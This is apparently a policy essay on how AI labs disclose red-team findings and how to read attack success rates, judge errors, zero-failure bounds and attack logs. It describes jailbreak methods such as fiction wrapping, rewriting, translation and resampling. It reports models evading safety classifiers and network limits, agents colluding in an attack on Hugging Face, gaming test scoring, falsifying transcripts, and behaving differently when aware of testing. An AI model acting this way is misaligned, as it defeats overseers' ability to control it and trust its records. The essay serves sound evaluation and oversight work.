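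For some AI flaws this works very well. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that could, in certain conditions, let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijack of the AI agent and worked about half the time. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Labs have an advantage over most software makers because they run their models on their own servers, so one repair reaches every customer at once.

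The custom of keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed fits jailbreaks less well. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, but a new filter may catch most versions of an attack and miss a few. Anthropic's July classifier blocked one technique almost every time, but the cases it missed could still be a reason to keep the technique secret. A technique may therefore stay secret indefinitely.

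A fixed deadline avoids that problem. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after telling the developer about a security vulnerability in a public system, unless both agree to an extension and the developer is making an honest effort. For biological vulnerabilities, the Forum suggests waiting for a patch or for a set period, such as 12 months. The choice matters a lot when Anthropic can replace a model in ten weeks, because customers may still be using the system after 60 days, but a disclosure after a year is mostly of historical interest.

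One attack may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The finder has to decide which labs to tell, each additional recipient could leak the attack, and the slowest lab delays publication for everyone. Transluce's policy allows it to warn other developers if it reasonably believes a flaw will transfer, but gives no estimate of how often flaws do.

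The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because nobody can fix the copies already in circulation. A deadline doesn't help with those copies, and Transluce may withhold the dangerous details altogether.

Transluce reserves advance notice mainly for flaws that have a feasible technical fix and could soon help an attacker, such as universal jailbreaks. It treats problems such as flattery or deception case by case. Telling the public about those at once may be better, since users can switch to a safer product and criminals gain little. A lab that wanted to delay an embarrassing report would have a reason to call the problem a security vulnerability.

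People who find flaws also need a way to report them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The sample goes far beyond the leading labs, some of which have since opened new channels. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) still argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix one once they know about it. A lab without a working channel has weak grounds for complaint when someone posts a jailbreak online.

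### What each kind of material is worth to each side

"Red-team evidence" covers very different things, and an argument for hiding one of them often doesn't apply to the next. The table weighs six.

| Material | What an attacker gains from release | What a checker gains | How to keep most of the checking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary counts | Almost nothing, unless a fine breakdown points to the weakest topic | The size of the test, the success rate, a comparison between models | Publish at once; merge categories that would expose an unrepaired weakness |
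| Judge instructions | For weapons topics, a list of what makes an answer useful | Whether the bar for success was fair; a way to regrade results | Publish the general standard and harmless graded examples; show assessors the full text |
| Attack categories | Hints about what works and what nobody has tried | Gaps in the testing | Publish broad categories at once; delay the details of a gap until the lab has tested it |
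| Full transcripts | Useful steps, near misses and private data | The best evidence of what happened and whether the verdicts were right | Let an assessor draw a random sample from the full set; publish redacted examples |
| Working attacks | Something to use immediately, perhaps on several models | Proof that the break is real; a way to test the repair | Share with affected labs and an assessor; publish after a repair or a fixed deadline |
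| Hidden test prompts | In some fields, dangerous questions | Whether the test measured what the lab claims | Show assessors the current set; publish harmless prompts after retiring them |

AISI's incident figures show how much a count can reveal without helping anyone break into a system. Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's actions outside the test all came from one run, Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs with such actions. That is about one in five of its runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and many of the actions were connected.

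AISI published an equally harmless finding in December 2025. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), AISI's researchers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. That is important for customers to know, and it gives criminals little help because they presumably already assumed that attacks were worth trying.

Whether judge instructions are safe to publish depends on the subject. If a program checks whether an attacker has encrypted a file, publishing its rule reveals very little. A marking scheme for answers about nerve agents is riskier to publish because it may list the details that separate a useful answer from a vague one. The lab could publish its general standard, for example that an answer must contain enough detail for a trained chemist to follow, and let outside chemists see the rest.

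Attack categories are mostly safe to publish, but disclosing gaps in the testing carries more risk. If a lab admits that nobody tried attacks in Hindi, attackers learn where to begin, but customers also learn that the lab's claim doesn't cover Hindi, which they need to know before they rely on it. The lab could address both concerns by briefly delaying disclosure while it runs the missing tests, provided that it doesn't describe its testing as comprehensive in the meantime.

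Redaction works well on transcripts when the sensitive part is incidental to the claim being checked. If Anthropic removes a victim's name and passwords, readers can still follow how Mythos 5 reasoned that the real internet was a simulation. When the dangerous passage is also the disputed one, as in the Trajectory Labs sessions, restricting who may see it works better. Sampling helps when there are many transcripts, provided the assessor chooses which ones to read. At the time of its July disclosure, Anthropic was discussing a fuller check, in which METR would see all the transcripts.

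The Forum's biological tiers lead to broadly similar answers, though they would keep more of the detailed interpretation of results among trusted experts. The Forum's members couldn't agree on how widely to share the methods that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. Many of the experts it consulted wanted these methods made public. The brief leaves them in the middle tier and suggests that labs could at least publish how much effort was involved, such as the number of hours.

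### Secrecy also hides weak tests

A lab can cite "security" to withhold either a dangerous recipe or a test that its staff rushed, and readers can't tell which it is withholding. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that labs sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release, and argues that fuller reporting would let more experts suggest improvements. The Forum's own report lists mistakes that reviewers find in safety arguments, including selective use of favourable data and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Someone outside the team has to see the argument to catch these mistakes.

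Secrecy is also hardest to justify when a lab claims that every attack failed, because the log should then contain no working attack. The Forum reports that some experts similarly want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. An attacker has little to learn from the evidence if that claim is true, and outsiders have more reason to want to check the claim.

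The argument for publishing the logs behind a null result is weaker for tests of safeguards than for tests of abilities. A model behind a filter may still know how to make a weapon, and a prompt that nearly got through gives another attacker a good starting point. A log behind the claim "no universal jailbreak" may also contain dozens of narrow jailbreaks and successful attacks that the judge missed. These are good reasons not to post the whole log online, but they don't justify withholding it from an independent expert. A lab that refuses to show it even to an expert should expect readers to give its null result very little weight.

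### Checking what the black bars cover

Readers can't check a redaction if they don't know that it exists. So the lab should mark each place where it removed something, indicate how much it removed, and give a reason specific enough to check. For example, if the reason is "This passage names a step in making a pathogen", a biologist with the original could tell whether that's true. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows the company to request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second ground covers anything OpenAI hasn't published, so no examiner could find that OpenAI had misapplied it.

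Someone outside the lab also has to read the unredacted report. A long report might contain a few dozen redactions, which one qualified person could review in a day or two. She could then publish how many she thought unjustified and whether any of them concealed a fact that weakens the lab's conclusion, without revealing the fact. Transluce's right to say whether redactions affected its conclusions covers part of this. Ideally, the reviewer would not have written the report, since an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to let a doubtful redaction pass.

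Redactions should also expire. A lab could attach a date or a condition to each one, such as the repair of the flaw or the retirement of the model, and then restore the text. Some passages about weapons would have to stay redacted. Readers could compare the rest with the reasons the lab gave for removing them, so a lab that cited "security" to hide a sloppy test would risk being found out.

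## What can an attack success rate prove?

Even if a lab redacted nothing and an honest assessor confirmed every count, readers would know only how often the attacks succeeded in one test. Most readers want to know something broader, such as whether the model would hold up against other attackers or whether it is safer than the last one. Getting from the count to these broader claims takes statistics, most of which readers can do on a calculator if the lab publishes the right numbers.

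### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a poll of a thousand voters is an estimate of opinion in a whole country. The quantity behind the estimate is the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which specifies:

- a distribution of goals, meaning the full range of forbidden requests that the tested ones represent;
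- a success criterion, which says exactly what kind of answer counts as undesirable;
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's tries, tools and knowledge.

A lab can only approximate these. It tries perhaps 60 forbidden requests out of all those an attacker might make, and relies on a judge to apply the criterion. Changing the requests, the judge or the number of tries can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

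An attack success rate is usually the share of their goals that the attackers met. In the invented report, the contractors met three of their 60 goals in 41,200 requests, so their rate is 5%. A lab that divided the three successes by the number of requests could report 0.007% from the same test.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however carefully each hospital counted. Measurement validity means each rate accurately measures its own probability. Rates that meet the first requirement can still fail the second, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes about one model's answers than about the other's.

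These requirements apply to rates. A red team that only wants examples of what can go wrong doesn't need to meet them.

### More tries, higher rate

If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. More tries therefore raise the chance of success even when the attack and the model stay the same. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of success within 10 tries, 63% within 100 and 98% within 392.

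Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a published comparison in which researchers tested their own jailbreak against an older one on Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. The comparison reported success rates of 89% for the new jailbreak and 31% for the older one. The new method collected 392 answers to each request, eight from each of 49 model settings, and picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method got a single final answer per request. This difference could account for much of the gap, so the two percentages can't establish which jailbreak is better.

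The same researchers then measured how often an attacker could succeed by simply repeating a request. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, the judge scored at least one answer as a success. In the earlier comparison, sending each request once without a jailbreak had succeeded 31% of the time on that model, the best jailbreak had succeeded 88% of the time, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of those jailbreaks evidently gave an attacker little advantage over repeating the request.

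In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw something similar at an ordinary level of randomness. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. When they tried each request once, none of their three judges counted any as successful. When they sent each request 100 times, one judge, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, counted half of the requests as met.

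Both experiments used old models without the filters and account bans that surround a commercial product in 2026, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. But success rates still depend on the number of tries. If a system card gives a success rate without that number, readers can't tell whether testers attacked a robust model for weeks or tried a weak one once.

The budget can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction with one that keeps rewriting it. The rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time and the fiction attack 32% when rewriting had five parallel searches of up to five rounds each and the fiction attack had one answer. When both could produce at most five answers, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The second comparison also cut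 the number of rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

No single budget of tries is correct, because some attackers can make far more than others. A lab can allow for this by reporting how many goals the attackers had met after one try, ten, a hundred and so on.

### Why one average can't be scaled up

The formula gives the correct hundred-try rate from a lab's single-try rate only if all goals are equally difficult. Suppose attacks on each of two models succeed on 1% of single tries, averaged over 100 goals. On the first model, every goal has a 1% chance of success per try, so an attacker who makes 100 tries at each goal will meet about 63 of them. On the second, one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, so the attacker will meet only one goal, however many tries he makes.

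OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but this figure doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed by repeating his requests. If it comes from one try per request, his success rate on a single try is at most 8.5%, since some of the answers he gets may be useless to him. Taking the rate as 8.5%, if each request had that chance of getting through on every try, ten tries would raise his success rate to 59% and fifty tries to 99%. If the same 8.5% of requests always got through and the others never did, his success rate would stay at 8.5% however many times he tried.

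Attack success rates are much more informative when reported for two different numbers of attempts instead of one. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down prompt injection results by the number of attempts. In one setting, where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

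If every attempt had had the same 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's success rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. Instead, about a fifth of the attacks were still failing after 200 attempts, so some targets must have been far harder than others. A buyer could not have learned this from either rate alone. The 17.8% rate for a single attempt would have suggested that a sustained attack was almost certain to succeed, and the 78.6% rate after 200 attempts does not show how quickly the easy targets fell.

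Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to predict large budgets from small ones. They first measure how the chance of success varies from goal to goal, using for example 100 tries at each. They then fit a curve in which the share of unbroken goals shrinks as a power of the number of tries:

unbroken share at N tries ≈ unbroken share at n tries × (n/N)^α

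The exponent α depends on how many goals are nearly impossible to break. When there are many, α is small and the attacker's success rate rises only slowly with extra tries. In experiments, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, while a simple baseline was off by 12.

Drawing such a curve through Anthropic's two unprotected figures gives a success rate of around 86% at 1,000 attempts. This is a rough guess, because the curve is based on only two points and the method assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. It is still better than the 100% from the simple formula.

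Feng and colleagues also found that ranking attacks by their single-try success rate can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple alterations to the text of a request did worse than a more elaborate jailbreak on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

### Requests that weren't harmful and judges that were wrong

A success rate also depends on whether the "forbidden" requests are actually forbidden. The 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to test. They found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models and presented this as a failure to enforce the ban.

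This also limits what the 83% from plain resampling can show, because that experiment used the same 160 requests. The result is good evidence that repetition raises a score, but poor evidence that Llama 2 would give dangerous help with 83% of dangerous requests.

Mild requests also distort comparisons between topics. If a lab reports a higher attack success rate for cybercrime than for biological weapons, its safeguards may be weaker on cybercrime, or its cybercrime questions may have been easier to answer without doing harm.

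The judge can go wrong in two ways. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is a, the rate that the judge will report on average is:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. Attacks succeed half the time on each, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly, but the expected score is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. These figures imply that the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. A lab could therefore truthfully report that its judge was 80% accurate on both systems and still publish a 14-point difference between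 two equally safe systems.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of two older Claude models in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. With a rule-based judge, attack success rates were 24% for Haiku and 40% for 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, they were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap when they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 96% of these attacks as successes, while the judge that scored specificity and persuasiveness counted 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 final answers the researchers read, the model had only translated the request back into English.

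A judge that reports fewer successes isn't necessarily more accurate. In the same study, a trained classifier gave the fiction attack a success rate of zero, while the judge that had been severe on the translations gave it 37%. Someone would have to read the answers to decide which was right. The researchers didn't do that systematically, and they say nobody has independently validated their judge in this setting.

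When successes are rare, false positives can swamp the real ones. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. It will report about 2.9%, and roughly two thirds of its "successes" will be mistakes. If the lab knows both error rates, it can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In this example, the correction depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the lab had wrongly believed that rate was 2.5%, it would have calculated a true rate of about 0.4%.

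Repeated tries greatly amplify the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the lab counts a goal as met when any of 100 answers is flagged, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of goals. An attack that really works 1% of the time would produce the same result, so outsiders can't tell from the final percentage whether the model or the judge was at fault. In the experiment with 100 repeated requests, the judge that looked for refusal phrases reported a 100% success rate, while the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading of the answers.

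Labs should have people recheck a sample of the judge's verdicts, including verdicts that an attack failed, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system and each kind of attack.

### What zero failures can establish

A lab whose prompts produce no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate, though it can't conclude that the rate is zero. Kaur calculates this limit for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests. If the true failure rate were 0.57%, 520 independent prompts would produce no failures about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate that result would be rarer. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives almost the same answer.

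An attack success rate of one in 174 may be low enough for mild rudeness, but it is plainly too high for help with a nerve agent, because an attacker can send 174 requests in an afternoon.

Before running a test, a lab can also choose a failure rate it would consider unacceptable and calculate how likely a model with that rate would be to pass.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed to push that chance below 5% |
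|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A 520-prompt test is more than enough to catch a model that fails once in a hundred prompts, but a model that fails once in a thousand would pass more often than not.

Some misbehaviour is that rare. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that monitoring of internal use had caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a run of 520 samples would usually contain none, and Anthropic found them because it was monitoring far more completions than that.

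None of this mathematics is new. A medical journal published the formula for the highest plausible failure rate after a test with no failures in 1983, and Kaur doesn't claim it as original. The choice of failure rates is weaker, because Kaur took them from sparse published estimates. The table shows what follows if a model fails at a rate of 1% or 0.1%, but nobody has established that any current model does.

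Kaur uses the same reasoning against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If a model's failure rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14, which is substantial evidence. If the rate must be either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

The paper adds that, in the 1% case, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is correct, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. A single failure therefore also favours the safer rate, but less strongly than a clean run does.

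Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more data than putting an upper bound on either model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a lab would need about 3,700 prompts per model. With 520, it would have a 23% chance. A lab that runs a few hundred prompts on two versions and finds no significant difference has therefore learned very little, and any claim that the two are "comparably robust" needs to include the number of trials.

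Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives few exact counts, but it does report that Gray Swan succeeded on two of 200 chat queries. That is a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12% to 3.6%. Both successes came from the 100 dual-use queries, where the rate is 2% and the interval runs from 0.24% to 7%. Gray Swan had no successes on the 100 harmful queries, so we can be 95% confident only that this attacker's success rate on such queries is below about 3%.

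Even these intervals hold only for queries like those in the test. A model could refuse every prompt a lab's testers wrote and still comply with a kind they never considered. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found that prompts within the same set resembled one another much more than they resembled the real queries. A test of attacks ought to differ from ordinary use, so this is only weak evidence against the prompt sets. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Labs presumably have plenty in their own misuse records.

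### Related prompts and long campaigns

All of these calculations treat the prompts as independent, but testers often write a few dozen basic requests and then reword each one many times. If the model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the next, so the tenth wording adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for correlated results with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In red-teaming, m is the number of prompts in each family of related prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives approximately the number of independent prompts that would give as much information.

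If the 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9, and the prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the design effect is 3.4 and the equivalent number is about 153. After a run with no successful attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1% for families of ten and 2% for families of 25. If all 520 prompts were rewordings that always got the same response, the lab would in effect have tested one prompt. Kaur warns that the design-effect shortcut is only approximate and recommends a model that handles the correlation directly.

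The problem is worse with human red teams, because each message builds on the last reply. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different operator to start over without knowing what the first one learned.

Counting this way makes the 2,000-hour claim much weaker. If the team ran one long campaign and it failed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 95%. After five failed campaigns the limit is 45%, and after ten it is 26%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 failed campaigns.

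Anthropic's two classifier bounties come closer to providing that many. If each of the 183 people in the private test worked alone, their failure to find a universal jailbreak puts the chance that a similar participant would find one below about 1.6%. In the public test, Anthropic credited one clear universal jailbreak among 339 participants, or about 0.3%. At that rate, a group of 183 people would find no universal jailbreak 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two bounties used different questions, prizes and versions of the system, but the private test would probably have found none even if its system had been as easy to break as the public one.

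Even when a campaign counts as one trial, two months of work by ten specialists is worth more than one person's afternoon, because the specialists are more likely to break a weak system. A lab can measure how likely they are to do so only by giving them a weak system to attack.

### Would the testers have found a hole?

Kaur's formula for weighing a failed campaign needs q1, the probability that such a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model, and q0, the probability that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

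If a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, its failure to break a model divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Someone who had thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10%. Kaur's passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to supply as much evidence, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptably safe ones on 0.05%.

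Another team might break 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, perhaps because its judge counts trivial answers as successful attacks. One failure by this team reduces the odds that a model is unsafe only to two thirds of their previous value. Even five failures in a row are slightly weaker evidence than a single failure by the more discriminating team. Yet both teams could advertise the same 90% success rate against unsafe models. These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't attribute them to any real red team.

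A lab can estimate q1, the chance that a campaign breaks a vulnerable model, by having the team also attack a model known to be vulnerable (a positive control). The team must have the same budget and judge for both models and not know which is which. The testers' failure to break the new model is informative if they break the control in nine campaigns out of ten, but almost uninformative if they break it in only one out of ten. The lab also needs to run enough campaigns against the control, because nine successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

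The choice of control matters too. Almost anyone can get forbidden answers from a model with no safeguards, so success there shows only that the goals are achievable and that the judge can recognise a success. An older product with a known but hard-to-find vulnerability is a better test of skill. Even this control can overstate the testers' skill if they rely on attacks suited to older models. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had low published attack success rates because they had been tested with such attacks.

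A lab may have no model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe from which to estimate q0. It can then state an upper limit on q0, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence the null result provides.

A control can also overstate a test's power if the new model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own analysis, awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit covered the model's own conduct, not jailbreaks, and a separate filter that only scans for dangerous text would be less affected. But part of a product's resistance comes from the model's own refusals. If the model refuses more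 readily when it suspects a test, the red team will find the product harder to break than a criminal would.

### The numbers a lab has to give

Some of what readers need is a matter of words, chiefly which version the team attacked and what counted as success. The numbers can fit in a short table. Without them, readers can't tell what a rate of 5%, or of zero, means:

- the number of goals the team attempted and the number it met, as whole numbers;
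- the number of tries allowed per goal, with the count of successes at a small budget as well as at the full one;
- the judge's true and false positive rates on this system's answers, and how many answers people rechecked to estimate them;
- the number of independent trials, meaning separate campaigns or unrelated families of prompts;
- the number of times the same team, with the same budget, attacked a model known to be breakable, and how often it succeeded.

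## Are the attack logs complete, and was the tested system the one released?

An outsider with a lab's attack log can calculate most of those numbers herself. But she can rely on the results only if the log contains every attempt, and customers should care about them only if the lab attacked the system it later sold.

### What a log should contain

These fields would let an assessor redo a lab's calculations.

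| Field | What the lab records | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A running number for each attempt, and its campaign | The number of attempts; gaps in the sequence |
| Attacker | A code for each tester or attack program | How the testers divided the work; how many campaigns were independent |
| Goal | The forbidden result the attacker wanted | The share of goals met after one try, ten or a hundred |
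| Exchange | The full input and output, with any tool use and reasoning | Whether the verdict was right; how varied the attacks were |
| System | The model snapshot, filters, settings, instructions and tools | Whether the system changed during the test; whether it matches the product |
| Outcome | Answered, refused, blocked by a filter or crashed | Which safeguard stopped the attack; how many runs crashed |
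| Effort | Start and end times, and computing costs | Hours of actual work; the cost of each success |
| Verdict | The judge, its decision and any later change, with reasons | The success rate; the judge's errors; how often staff overruled it |

In the invented report, twelve contractors made 41,200 requests between 3 and 28 August. Suppose the log shows that one of them sent 30,000 of those requests with a script over two nights. The other eleven then averaged about 39 requests a day each. If the script only reworded 40 basic prompts, the test was also much narrower than the total suggests. Readers of the published report would have no way to know about the script or the 40 prompts.

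An assessor could also calculate the cost of each success, which OpenAI, in its playbook for outside evaluators, recommends considering. If the contractors spent $6,000 on computing to meet three goals, each success cost an average of $2,000. A success rate that looks low may not be reassuring if a criminal can easily afford to keep trying.

In 2022 Anthropic published a log with many of these fields, covering 38,961 attacks by paid crowdworkers on its early language models. It included the transcripts, each model's size and type, a code for each attacker and the attackers' ratings of their own success, so anyone could regrade the results.

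Contests have since produced larger collections. In 2025, Microsoft and academic researchers released more than 208,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a contest to hijack a simulated email assistant. These attacks are useful for designing defences, but they can't help anyone check a claim about a product like Fable 5.1.

### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's transcripts

The best recent example of outsiders reading a lab's raw transcripts is the investigation that followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators received and how they checked it.

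OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they worked out that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents' reasoning also provided evidence about their motives that a list of actions could not have. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat.

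For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part in the final attack than those that only helped prepare it. After the investigators pointed out this set's limits, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The investigators then substantially revised their report. Among other things, they learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

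They also tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the set captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

An assessor could check a red team's log in the same way, by starting from a separate record of the same events. She might take 100 random conversations from a contractor's own files and look for each one in the lab's log. If she found them all, she could be 95% confident that the log was missing at most about 3% of the contractor's conversations. She could also start from the log and look for matching files to check whether the entries were genuine, but that wouldn't help her find missing ones.

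The transcripts were hard to read even with OpenAI's cooperation. Each had a start and end time but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Many transcripts were also far too long for people to read in full, so the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. One instance of the model missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

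The agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, easily spotted cases, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. So a log can contain false entries even if the lab keeps it honestly. To prevent this, the lab would need to record each attempt on a separate system that the model under test can't reach.

The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more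 than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

METR had said that a full investigation of such an incident might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The three investigators had six days instead of the two originally planned, and they credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice.

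### Tests that never reach the log

A lab can mislead readers with accurate logs by publishing only some of them. Suppose five teams attack a model independently and each has a 50% chance of breaking it. There is a 97% chance that at least one team will fail, and the lab could publish only that team's log.

Kaur's proposal that labs register tests in advance would make this harder. A red team's plan should list every campaign, the version of the system, the goals, the budget, the judge and the stopping conditions. Without stopping conditions, a lab could end a campaign while the results still looked good.

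A plan can change as red teamers follow up on weaknesses they find, as long as the lab dates and explains each change. If some goals are too sensitive to publish, the lab can deposit the full plan with an assessor and publish only the number of campaigns.

The lab can also make later edits to a log detectable by publishing a hash of it, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Publishing the hash doesn't reveal the log. An assessor who later receives the log can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, she has the same file the lab had when it published the hash.

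A lab that waits for the results can remove embarrassing entries before it calculates the hash. If a judge grades the answers after the campaign, the lab should therefore publish the hash before grading begins. Human attackers often know at once when they have succeeded, so the lab should publish a hash after each of their sessions. It should also tie each hash to a registered campaign, because otherwise it could publish hashes for several versions of a log and later produce only the most flattering one.

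Hashing takes little compute and programmers have relied on it for decades, so a lab could start now. A hash can only show whether the log has changed since it was hashed, so an assessor still has to check whether the verdicts are right.

An outside reviewer can check the lab's verdicts by re-scoring a random sample of log entries. She should choose the sample after the lab has published a hash of the logs, so that the lab can't alter the entries she will see. Her graders shouldn't know the original verdicts.

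The sample can be a little smaller than the 200 entries in the earlier example. If 2% of the verdicts are wrong, re-scoring 150 random entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, because the chance of finding none is 0.98^150, or about 5%. A small team might regrade that many in a few days, and the chance would be almost the same for a log ten times as long.

A sample of 150 entries is more useful for detecting wrong verdicts than for counting them. If the graders find exactly one, the whole log of 41,200 entries could plausibly contain from about 7 to about 1,500. The assessor would need a larger sample to say how far off the lab's success rate was.

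Neither hashing nor sampling can reveal an attempt that nobody logged. A lab can calculate a valid hash for an incomplete log, and an assessor can only sample entries that exist. If the red team attacked the model through an account without logging, both checks would still pass.

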